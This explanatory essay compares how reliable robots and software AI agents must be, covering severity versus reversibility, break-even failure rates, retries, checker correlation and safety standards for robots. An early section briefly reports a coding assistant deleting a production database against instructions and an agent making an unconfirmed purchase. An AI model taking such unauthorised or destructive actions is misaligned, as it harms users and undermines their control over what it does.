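# Irreversible physical failures and recoverable software failures: why robots and AI agents need different reliability

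## The claim that robots cannot afford mistakes and software agents can

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. Factories run about five million industrial robots, as Rachman, Lemon and Brady report in *What “Safe Robot” Means* (2026), and most of these repeat a single job, such as spray-painting cars. A newer kind of robot runs on foundation models, the large neural networks behind chatbots, and its developers want it to work in homes and hospitals, among unfamiliar people and objects. A software agent is a language model that uses tools to act on files, accounts, websites or other programs. Anyone can use a software agent today. General-purpose robots mostly appear in test facilities and demonstration videos, as Newman points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026).

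Roboticists often explain this difference by the consequences of failure. A robot's mistake can injure a bystander, break the robot or whatever it is holding, and lead to a claim for damages, and no command can undo the physical harm. A software agent's mistake is usually text or code that the user can read, reject and ask the agent to redo. On this view, a robot must be nearly perfect before anyone can sell it, while a software agent can be useful even if it is right only most of the time.

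In *AI robots can go rogue*, a post on the Oxford Martin School's website, Barez (2026) writes that a lapse of judgment in a text interface produces a typo or an invented fact, while in the physical world it may be "completely irreversible". Barez, who leads technical work at an AI governance group at the school, gives the example of a robot pouring from a kettle, where the tilt and the flow are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. He adds that nobody yet knows who would pay for the injury, because the user gave the order, one company built the body and another trained the model, and no court has tested the existing liability rules on such a case. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation, similarly calls failures in real use "costly, difficult to diagnose, and often irreversible".

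Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. The multiplication is right, but estimating the danger also requires knowing what share of those mistakes hurt someone. Some are harmless, such as a gripper closing a centimetre short of a towel.

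Barez's comparison has a similar weakness because it sets a mild software failure beside a serious physical one. Software agents have made worse mistakes than typos. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database against instructions, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The claim therefore has to be either about typical failures in each domain or about how bad the worst ones are.

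### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, accepts that robots must not make mistakes but rejects the claim that software agents can. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that he had taken a perfect ride in a Waymo test car around 2014 and thought the product was close, but it took about another decade. He attributes the delay to a wide gap between demonstration and product. He thinks this gap is widest where the consequences of failure are too severe, and his main example is driving.

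But he argues that code a company actually runs shares this property with driving, because one mistake can open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. A car can injure or kill, and he says that in software "it's almost unbounded how terrible something could be". He exempts "vibe coding", in which people casually have a model write programs and little depends on the result.

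Karpathy describes the work of turning a demonstration into a product as a "march of nines". Reliability is the share of attempts, or of operating hours, without failure, and engineers count it in nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each further nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. Karpathy claims that each nine takes about the same amount of work. If that amount is *W*, building a system that fails once in 10<sup>n</sup> attempts takes about *n* × *W*. For the robot that makes 10,000 movements a day, this rule gives the following:

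| Reliability per movement | Mistakes | Work so far |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 a day | 1 *W* |
| 99% | 100 a day | 2 *W* |
| 99.9% | 10 a day | 3 *W* |
| 99.99% | 1 a day | 4 *W* |
| 99.999% | 1 every 10 days | 5 *W* |
| 99.9999% | 1 every 100 days | 6 *W* |

A demonstration needs only the reliability in the top row. This is why Karpathy says demonstrations don't impress him. A team that has shown a system working nine times in ten may have done only a sixth of the work.

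The size of *W* is a matter of judgment. Karpathy guesses that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or roughly two years for each. Rodney Brooks, who has worked in robotics for almost five decades, estimates in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* that a technology needs ten or more years after the laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each additional nine. Both treat the effort per nine as constant, but Brooks's estimate of the time per nine is about five times Karpathy's. These are rules of thumb from experience and aren't reliable enough for forecasting.

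The consequences of failure help determine which row of the table a product must reach before people will accept it, but not how much work reaching that row takes. Brooks attributes the amount of work to the variability of the physical world, where objects are never exactly where they were last time and people behave unpredictably.

Patel put the common view to Karpathy in the same interview. He said that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to go seven years without a mistake. (The two figures don't fit together well, since they imply about 57,000 miles a year, but the argument doesn't depend on them.) Patel then noticed a problem with the comparison. A coding agent writes without pause, so it produces seven years' worth of human output in far less than seven years. Even if it makes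 catastrophic mistakes as rarely per line as a careful engineer, it makes more of them per year. Karpathy added that software engineering may be the harder problem in some ways, because it involves thousands of tasks while driving is only one.

Parts of that interview are out of date. Karpathy was then sceptical of coding agents, but he changed his mind after they crossed what he called a threshold of coherence in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. He also said that Waymo had very few cars. It now has about 4,000 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, as DiMauro reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). Neither change affects his point about production software. If anything, trusting agents with more important code gives them more chances to do serious damage.

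Sergey Levine, a professor at Berkeley and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, disputes the claim about robots. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that in many manipulation tasks (work with arms and hands) a robot can make a mistake, correct it and learn from it. Driving rarely allows this, because mistakes do too much harm. He grants that some manipulation is safety-critical too. If Karpathy is right that software can fail catastrophically and Levine is right that robots can often fail without much harm, then whether a task is physical or digital does not determine how serious its mistakes are.

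### Severity and reversibility

Much of the disagreement comes from packing several properties into the phrase "cannot afford mistakes".

*Severity* is how bad the harm from a failure is, whereas reliability measures only how often failures happen. An agent that accidentally deletes records once in a thousand tasks is as reliable as one that sorts a list wrongly at the same rate, but deleting records does more harm. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how bad the violations are, using weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. They also leave the resulting safety score out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look fine on average.

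Whether anyone can undo the harm is a further question, and actions fall into three classes:

- A *reversible* action is one whose earlier state the actor can restore in full. An agent that gives a folder the wrong name can change it back.
- A *compensable* action cannot be erased, but a further action makes it good at a known cost. A shop's agent that charges a customer twice can issue a refund.
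- An *irreversible* action has effects that nobody can restore or make good at an acceptable cost. Barez's scalded child is an example.

Whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances as well as on the action. A company that deletes a database can restore it from a recent backup, but without one the loss may be permanent.

Severe failures are often irreversible, which is probably why people conflate severity with irreversibility, but a failure can be either one without the other. If a household robot breaks a cup from a set that is no longer sold, nobody can restore or replace the cup, so the action is irreversible but trivial. (An ordinary cup, which costs a few dollars to replace, would be compensable.) If a software agent enters a wrong setting and takes a company's website offline for a day, an engineer who finds the setting can restore it in a minute, and the site returns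 exactly as it was. The action was reversible, but restoring the setting doesn't recover the sales the company lost while the site was down.

Agia calls robot failures costly and often irreversible. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. A robot can tolerate many irreversible failures if each is trivial, while a software agent cannot tolerate many reversible failures if each is expensive, unless something catches them early.

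### What the cost of failure is supposed to explain

People use the consequences of failure to explain both why robots need high reliability and why they have not reached it. These are different facts, and an argument for the first does not automatically support the second. For example, the serious consequences of a surgeon's mistakes explain why surgeons must be good, but not why surgery is difficult.

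The harm a failure can do is plainly part of the reason robots need to be reliable, as the kettle shows. Brooks gives another reason, which is commercial and involves no injury. Customers must be able to assume that a robot will work every time without its designers present; otherwise it frustrates them and they begin to doubt that it makes their lives better. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot that handles laboratory vials, completes its demonstration and still fails to produce usable samples over a working day. Such a robot might be worthless even if it never hurt anyone. The risk of harm may also call for something other than a more reliable robot. Barez himself wants zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and an emergency brake that works when the AI fails. Those measures would protect people without making the robot any better at its job.

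The consequences of failure seem to explain much less about why robots still fall short, because robots also fail when the consequences are trivial. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes experiments in which a two-armed robot had to push three blocks into a row or lift an object by ten centimetres. The best model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, which is impressive for a model that had never trained on real-robot data but is below even one nine (90%) of reliability. A version with narrower training succeeded in 7. Of its 23 failures, ten came from running out of the 25 rounds it was allowed and four from knocking the object over. Toppling a spray can injures nobody and leads to no lawsuit, but the robot still could not do the task dependably.

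Engineers give many technical reasons for this. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, both decline to say that their companies' flagship humanoids can handle any staircase or door. The article attributes much of the difficulty to force, because most learned controllers specify where a hand should go but not how hard it should press. Newman adds that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and that no robot hand matches its combination of flexibility, sensitivity and strength. Even Karpathy, when he predicted in March 2026 that robotics would lag behind digital work, cited the difficulty of manipulating matter and the capital required, and did not mention the consequences of mistakes, according to the transcript *Andrej Karpathy on code agents autoresearch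 and the loopy era of AI*.

Failures could still limit reliability indirectly, because robots learn partly by trial and error and get fewer trials if each error does serious damage. Something like this happened with walking robots. Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine that people had tried reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on robots long ago, but that robots with conventional motors broke whenever a learned movement went wrong. Springier motors let robots survive the falls, and progress followed. The damage that held reliability down was to the robots themselves and had nothing to do with injury or liability.

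It is less clear how far this applies to robot hands. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg also thinks that robots lack experience, but he gives a different cause. Language models trained on existing text that would take one person about 100,000 years to read. Nobody has a comparable record of hands at work. Even if mistakes did no damage, a human operator steering a robot to create one would still need eight hours to produce eight hours of data.

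## How the cost of failure and the chance of recovery set the reliability needed

A machine that sometimes fails can still be worth using if the benefits of its successes outweigh the harm from its failures. How often it can acceptably fail depends on how much a success is worth, how much harm a failure does, and how likely someone is to catch the failure and undo it in time.

### The break-even failure rate

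Let a successful attempt be worth *v*. After a failed attempt, a person or a program catches the failure and undoes it with probability *q*, which costs *c*. The rest of the time the failure stands and costs *L*. The average failure then costs *qc* + (1 − *q*)*L*. If a share *f* of attempts fail, the average attempt is worth

(1 − *f*)*v* − *f*[*qc* + (1 − *q*)*L*]

Setting this to zero and solving for *f* gives the break-even failure rate:

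*f* = *v* / (*v* + *qc* + (1 − *q*)*L*)

A machine that fails more often than this costs more than it brings in. The reliability it needs is 1 − *f*.

In the formula, *L* represents severity, and *q* and *c* represent reversibility. For a reversible action *c* is often close to zero, and for a compensable one it is the cost of the remedy, including staff time. The remaining share, 1 − *q*, covers failures that nobody notices in time and those that nobody could have undone.

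The dollar amounts in the table below are illustrative and come from no real product.

| Task | *v* | *c* | *q* | *L* | Break-even failure rate | Successes needed to pay for one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, good checks | 50 | 5 | 0.99 | 10,000 | 32% | 2.1 |
| Coding agent, weaker checks | 50 | 5 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 4.7% | 20 |
| Robot washing dishes | 5 | 1 | 0.95 | 30 | 67% | 0.5 |
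| Agent making payments | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 201 |
| Robot lifting a patient | 20 | 5 | 0.9 | 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 5,000 |

With these numbers, the payment agent needs to be far more reliable than the dishwashing robot, even though only the robot can break anything. Different numbers could reverse that order, so the table doesn't show whether robots in general need to be more reliable. The required reliability depends on the task's costs, and the calculation doesn't include whether the system is physical.

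The coding agent's two rows differ only in the share of failures that get caught. Missing 10% of failures instead of 1% raises the reliability the agent needs from 68% to about 95%. Much of the software agent's apparent tolerance for mistakes therefore comes from the tests and reviewers around it, and an agent without them needs to be more reliable.

Better recovery helps a robot in the same way. When (1 − *q*)*L* is much larger than the other terms, *f* is roughly *v* / ((1 − *q*)*L*), so cutting the uncaught share by nine-tenths lets the machine fail about ten times as often and still break even. If the patient-lifting robot's safeguards caught 99% of its failures instead of 90%, its break-even rate would rise from 0.02% to 0.2%. In Karpathy's terms, the robot would need one fewer nine of reliability. Whether it costs less to improve the safeguards or to make the robot fail less often will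 depend on the task.

Nobody would keep a dishwashing robot that failed two times in three, but the formula gives a break-even rate of 67% because it treats attempts as free. If each attempt costs *a* to run, the break-even rate becomes (*v* − *a*) / (*v* + *qc* + (1 − *q*)*L*). If hiring, powering and supervising the robot costs 4 dollars a load, the rate falls to 13%. The same adjustment applies if the household's next-best way of getting clean dishes leaves it 4 dollars better off, since the robot has to beat that. So a robot that does little damage may still need to be quite reliable to be worth using, which is close to Brooks's commercial argument.

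Checking also costs money on every task, because a reviewer has to read the good results as well as the bad ones. If the reviewer's time costs $10 per task, the well-checked coding agent's break-even rate falls from 32% to 26%.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent must be more reliable the more it works alone. They say coding assistants that still make mistakes are widely used because people review their work, and they suggest that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable unattended. In the formula, with the coding agent's values and the reviewer's wages ignored, an agent with 90% success breaks even once the reviewer catches about 95.5% of its failures.

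An agent can also raise *q* by giving up on a task. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count a system as behaving reliably when it notices that its reasoning is incomplete and either stops or hands the task to a person. Stopping forfeits *v* but avoids *L*, which is a poor trade when a robot is washing dishes but an excellent one when it is lifting a patient, provided that it notices the problem before it has lifted them.

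### What retries add

A system can also try again after a failure is caught, as long as the failed attempt did no lasting damage. An agent whose program fails its tests can start again from the saved version, but a robot that drops and breaks a plate can't try again without a new one.

If an agent gets three tries at a task, succeeds on each with a 70% chance, and has a perfect checker that rejects every wrong result, the chance that all three tries fail is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so 97.3% of tasks end with a right result. If the checker instead accepts one wrong result in ten, each try has a 70% chance of producing a right result, a 3% chance of producing a wrong result that the checker accepts, and a 27% chance of being rejected. The chance of ending with a right result is then 0.7 × (1 + 0.27 + 0.27²), or 94.0%. The chance of ending with an accepted wrong result is 0.03 × (1 + 0.27 + 0.27²), or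 4.0%. The remaining 2.0% of tasks end with no accepted result.

More tries barely improve on this. With unlimited tries, 95.9% of tasks (0.7 / 0.73) end with a correct result and the other 4.1% with a wrong one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out that if a checker accepts some wrong results, accuracy has a limit that more computing cannot raise.

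These sums assume that every try is a fresh draw with the same 70% chance. But some tasks are harder than others for a given agent, and it tends to fail on them again. In the extreme case, an agent always gets 70% of tasks right and always gets the other 30% wrong. Its success rate on one try is the same as before, but retrying rescues nothing and only gives the checker more chances to let a mistake through:

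| Tries | Fresh draws: right | Wrong but accepted | Nothing | Same tasks always fail: right | Wrong but accepted | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 3.0% | 27.0% | 70.0% | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 70.0% | 8.1% | 21.9% |
| 10 | 95.9% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 19.5% | 10.5% |

Real agents fall between the two halves of this table. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on filling in audit spreadsheets from the records of invented companies, with eight separate runs on each of 45 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them at the settings used, met every graded criterion on 69% of single tries. If each try independently had that chance of success, the model would pass 97% of tasks within three tries. It actually passed 82% within three tries and 87% within eight. It passed all eight tries on 44% of the tasks, compared with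 the roughly 5% expected from independent tries. The figures for passing within three or eight tries also assume a checker that can recognise a passing spreadsheet. The benchmark can do this with its answer key, but an accounting firm usually can't.

*UpSkill* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for how much repeated tries help. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two tries at the same task, *k* tries are worth about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Opus 5.5 passed both tries on 60% of the audit tasks, which implies a ρ of about 0.57. Its eight tries were therefore worth about 1.6 independent ones, and the rule predicts 85% success, close to the measured 87%. At that correlation, even unlimited tries would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

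One suggested reason that retries help less than expected is that an agent's failed attempts mislead its later ones. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) studies a coding agent that fixed 76.1% of the reported bugs in a benchmark on one try and 81.2% within three. Independent tries with the same success rate would have reached 98.6%. Yang attributes the shortfall to failed attempts staying in the text the model reads, and recommends clearing them before retrying. The advice is probably sensible, but the evidence for this explanation is thin. Yang's formula matches the 81.2% almost exactly because Yang used that figure to calculate the success rate of later tries. Two other coding agents fell even further short, although they started afresh each time. One reached 49.5% within five tries, where independent tries would have reached 86.7%. The audit runs were also separate. Differences in difficulty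 among tasks seem to be enough to produce a gap of this size, even if failed attempts don't mislead the model.

When a model fails, a different model sometimes succeeds where retrying the same one doesn't. *RetryRoute* (2026) reports that a retry at editing an image succeeded only 17% to 53% as often as a first try. In one comparison, after a model had failed once, its next attempt passed 14% of the time, while another model's attempt passed 44% of the time. Coding models seem to share more of their weaknesses. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested models on chains of twenty programming requests. When two models both failed in a chain, they first failed on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected if their failures were independent.

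Another option is to spend more effort on a single try. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra passed 44% of Huang and colleagues' audit tasks in one try and 65% within three, which cost up to $8.88. One try at maximum effort passed 71% and cost $8.27 on average. The single try also needed no checker to pick out the good attempt, which matters most when a bad attempt can't be undone.

The checker may also miss the same errors as the agent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports an experiment of 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When the two were copies of one model, both failed on 90% of the missions where either failed. Their failures overlapped less when they used different models, but it made no further difference whether those models came from different companies. A developer who measures a checker on assorted errors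 may therefore overestimate *q* for the errors that their own agent makes.

Some developers have several models vote instead of using a checker. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official web pages and list the hazards of chemicals. On chemicals with several listed hazards, the models failed on 0 of 70, 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 runs, and their majority vote failed on 1 of 70. Voting protected the system from its worst model but did not beat using the best one alone. The test covered only nine chemicals, so the exact rates mean little. The voting step can also fail, and they calculate that if it failed 5% of the time, the gain over the middle model would largely disappear.

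Accepting a wrong result does harm, which can limit how many tries are worth making. If each try is independent, the odds of a right result against an accepted wrong one stay the same, so if the first try is worth making, so is the hundredth. But if the agent keeps failing the same tasks, it solves the easy ones early and spends later tries mostly on tasks it can't do, so the results accepted later are more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on short programming problems, using each problem's ordinary tests to accept or reject answers and a much larger set of tests to determine which answers were right. When accepting a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right answer did good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones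 would make fewer mistakes, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the model.

Whether a task can be retried can change which agent is better. *Bank-World* (2026) reports results on 25 banking tasks with eight tries each. In one setting, a Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once but none on all eight tries, while Claude Opus completed 17 at least once and 6 on all eight. A bank that could check each result and discard the bad ones without harm would do better with Gemini. If the first attempt moved real money, Opus would be the better choice, but only for the six tasks it completed every time.

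### Learning before an irreversible act

Retrying can't fix an irreversible failure, so any correction has to come before the action, which makes information available beforehand more valuable. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analyzed this for decisions such as whether to build on wilderness whose future value is uncertain. The OECD credits them and Claude Henry, who published in the same year, with the concept of quasi-option value, which is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn something during the delay.

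Suppose an irreversible act gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 20 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so an agent choosing only between acting now and never acting would act. Now suppose the agent can give up 1 to find out beforehand whether the act will succeed. It then acts only if the act will succeed, and the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. Waiting can therefore be better than acting now, even when acting now has a positive expected value.

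If the act can be undone at a loss of 2, the agent can act at once and reverse the act if it turns out badly. With an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 2, acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 on average, which is more than learning first. Perfect information is worth up to 4 before the irreversible act but only 0.4 before the reversible one. An agent that never investigated before irreversible steps would therefore lose far more than the effort wasted by investigating before every reversible step.

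*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes Arrow and Fisher's measure, the value of learning, from Dixit and Pindyck's later measure, the net value of waiting. In the irreversible example, learning is worth 4, and waiting is worth 3 after subtracting what the agent pays for the information.

The investigation doesn't have to be perfect. If it spots only three-quarters of the bad cases and never raises a false alarm, the plan is worth 8 − 1 − 1, or 6. The plan is better than acting at once as long as the investigation spots more than a quarter of the bad cases. A software agent about to delete a folder can list the files in it first, and a robot can test its grip on a vase before lifting it. Irreversible actions need easy checks like these more than they need a generally better agent, although a check doesn't help if the agent misreads the result.

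### The cost of proof

All of this requires knowing *f* and *q*, and establishing a low failure rate takes many trials. If a machine's true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so *f* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report no complications so far, for any *n* above 30. After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above 3% with that confidence, but not a rate of 2%.

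The tasks in the first table need very different amounts of testing. By the exact formula, the well-checked coding agent would have to complete eight tasks without a failure to show that its failure rate is below its 32% limit. The payment agent would need about 600 payments without a failure, and the patient-lifting robot about 15,000 lifts. At five minutes a lift, one robot working nonstop would take 52 days. A developer can test hundreds of copies of a software agent on practice tasks at the same time, which is much harder to do with robots. However, the results prove little if the practice tasks don't resemble the real ones.

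The chance of recovery also has to be proven, which requires failures to test it on. To show that a safeguard misses no more than 1% of failures, testers need to see it catch about 300 in a row. An agent that fails on 5% of tasks would need about 6,000 tasks to produce that many failures, and a more reliable agent would need more. Testers can avoid running so many tasks by causing failures on purpose. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, made an agent's tools break down with a probability of 20% to see how well it coped.

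*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more deadly than human drivers. American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the required distance is 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

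This is a lower bound, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Less severe harm is much easier to study because it is more common. Drivers caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

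The harm a failure can cause thus holds back some robots regardless of how well they work. A car might already be safer than a human driver without its makers being able to show it. Showing it is easier with a larger fleet. On the same assumptions, Waymo's current fleet of about 4,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in under four months, but a company with twenty robots could not.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the RAND argument assumes neither the car nor the way people use it changes during the test. Its conclusion also holds if accident-free driving is the only evidence, but engineers usually have other evidence, such as simulations, near misses and tests of single parts. The assumption that the system stays the same may be the bigger problem, and it affects software agents more than cars. Pan and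 colleagues say that developers should retest whatever a change of model, prompt or tool affects, since the old results may no longer apply. A company that switches its payment agent to a new model every few months may have to collect its 600 clean payments again each time.

The 3/*n* figure is also a poor number to put into the break-even formula, because it is the highest rate that fits the evidence at the chosen confidence, not the most likely one. After 600 payments without a failure, the bound is 0.5%, but a tester who began with no opinion about the rate would now expect about 0.17%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism.

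Demanding proof before release also has a drawback. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that cars allowed on the road early might improve faster and save more lives overall, but that a crash by an immature car could turn the public against the whole industry. The risk of this backlash is part of *L*, and every company that makes driverless cars shares it.

### What the formula leaves out

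The formula combines gains and losses that fall on different people. When the robot lifts a patient, the hospital saves 20 dollars of labour, while the patient bears most of the million-dollar risk. A hospital that counted only a tenth of that loss as its own would accept a failure rate of 0.2%, ten times the rate in the table. Liability law can shift some of the loss back to the hospital. A patient can at least weigh the risk and refuse, but a pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot never agreed to the risk and gets nothing from the delivery.

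Putting a price on injury is also a simplification. Many people would reject the calculation whatever the value of *L*, because no number of clean dishes makes up for a scalded child. Safety-critical industries often limit the probability of the worst outcomes directly. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, proving this by flying would take three billion hours without such an error. Averages mislead even when all the losses are financial. The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $10,000, but a small company would survive only the smaller loss. If Karpathy is right that the harm from bad software is almost unbounded, a few very rare disasters could account for most of *L*, and nobody would be able to estimate it well.

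The formula also treats each attempt separately. A thousand payment agents that each make one payment a day and fail 0.5% of the time will get about five payments wrong every day if their failures are independent. If the agents are copies with a shared fault, the same average could mean 199 days without an error and then a thousand errors on the 200th. A bank's staff can trace and reverse five payments in an afternoon, but they may not manage a thousand before the recipients spend the money. *q* would then be lowest on the day with the most errors.

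## Injury and the safety engineering of robots

A robot can injure a person by hitting or crushing them, or by falling or dropping something on them. In a collision, the harm depends mainly on kinetic energy, ½*mv*². A 10-kilogram arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second has about 0.3 joules, as much as an apple dropped from 30 centimetres. A one-tonne transport vehicle moving at walking pace, 5 kilometres an hour, has nearly 1,000 joules.

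A gripper that closes slowly can still break a finger if its motor keeps pushing, so the danger of crushing depends on the force and how soon the grip opens again. When a robot drops something, the energy of the impact depends on the object's weight and the height of the fall, however carefully the robot was moving. A 20-kilogram box that falls one metre lands with about 200 joules. If a 65-kilogram humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 500 joules, roughly 1,600 times the energy of the slow arm.

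### Falling robots

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot, mainly because it might fall. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but his argument is mostly physics that anyone can check.

A humanoid robot can injure people when it falls because of how it balances. Human legs are springy, with tendons that store energy during one step and return it in the next. Today's humanoids are stiff, and they stay upright by using strong motors to pump energy into their legs whenever they start to tip. If the robot recovers, its legs get rid of the extra energy within a few hundred milliseconds by pushing against the ground. If it falls, the legs have nothing to push against, so they swing freely with that energy still in them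 and hit anyone in the way.

A commenter suggested that the robot could cut power to its motors once it sensed a fall. Brooks replied that the limbs would already be moving fast by then, "like an axe falling on you". Cutting the power only stops the motors from adding more energy.

Brooks then argues that people can stand fairly safely beside small humanoids, but that this is poor evidence that large ones are safe. If a robot doubles in height and keeps its proportions, its mass rises by a factor of 2³, or 8. He concludes that the motors must supply eight times as much energy. He adds that the true factor would be somewhat higher, because a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which only quadruples, so the larger robot needs proportionally thicker and heavier legs.

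For a robot twice as tall, the factor of eight is too low even without thicker legs. Brooks derives it from *F* = *ma*, because giving eight times the mass the same acceleration takes eight times the force. But energy is force times distance, and the larger robot's movements cover twice the distance, so the energy rises by a factor of 16. The energy of a fall, *mgh*, rises by the same factor, because *m* is eight times as large and *h* doubles. In general, the energy grows with the fourth power of size, so a robot 50% taller releases about 5.1 times as much energy, where Brooks's rule gives 3.4. A robot twice as tall hits the ground about 1.4 times as fast, whereas Brooks's rule would be right if both robots hit it at the same speed.

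The correction strengthens his argument, although real robots don't scale this neatly. Designers can use lighter materials and add padding, which reduces the injury that a given amount of energy causes. The same reader proposed both, and both are compatible with the scaling argument. That argument covers the severity of falls but not their frequency, for which Brooks offers an anecdote. He was far too close to a Digit, the humanoid made by Agility Robotics, when it fell over a few years ago, and he hasn't gone near a walking one since.

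A commenter who appeared to work at Agility told Brooks that factories already accept robots in separate enclosures, so humanoids raise no special regulatory problem in the short term. The commenter also called 24 months a conservative estimate for a Digit that could leave its enclosure and work near people in industry. Brooks replied that all timelines are conservative until they are not.

The 24 months, counted from the essay, end in September 2027. Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and says it can work near people without barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). All earlier models had to stay behind barriers, which limited their usefulness. An Agility executive said that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls. Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid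 Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026) reports that the new model should ship in 2027. The company therefore seems to be on schedule, but the launch doesn't settle whether Brooks was right to predict that nobody would certify such robots for shared spaces until someone found a much safer way to walk.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* also sets a goal that stops short of contact with people. It defines "cooperative safety" as working in the same space as people at a safe distance. The Digit 5 robot stops or sits down if it needs to avoid a collision. This is compatible with Brooks's advice about keeping a distance, but the robot is now responsible for keeping it.

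### How standards turn harm into a failure rate

Factory engineers have an established method for deciding how reliable a safeguard must be. It comes from ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the parts of a machine's control system that protect people. The designer applies it separately to each *safety function*, such as stopping a vehicle when someone is in its path. IFA (2017), a guide published by Germany's accident insurers, explains the three judgments the designer has to make:

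- *Severity*: the injury is either slight, meaning "normally reversible", or serious, meaning "normally irreversible" or fatal.
- *Exposure*: people are in the danger zone either rarely and briefly, or often. More than once every 15 minutes counts as often, and so does more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time.
- *Avoidance*: a person either has some chance of getting out of the way or has almost none.

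The answers lead to one of five performance levels, from a to e. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university course text, lists the range of dangerous failures per hour for each level. The last column below converts each level's highest permitted rate into years of continuous running.

| Level | Situations that require it | Dangerous failures per hour | At most one failure per |
|---|---|---|---|
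| a | Slight injury, rare exposure, avoidable | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 1.1 years |
| b | Slight injury, and either frequent exposure or hard to avoid | 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | 11 years |
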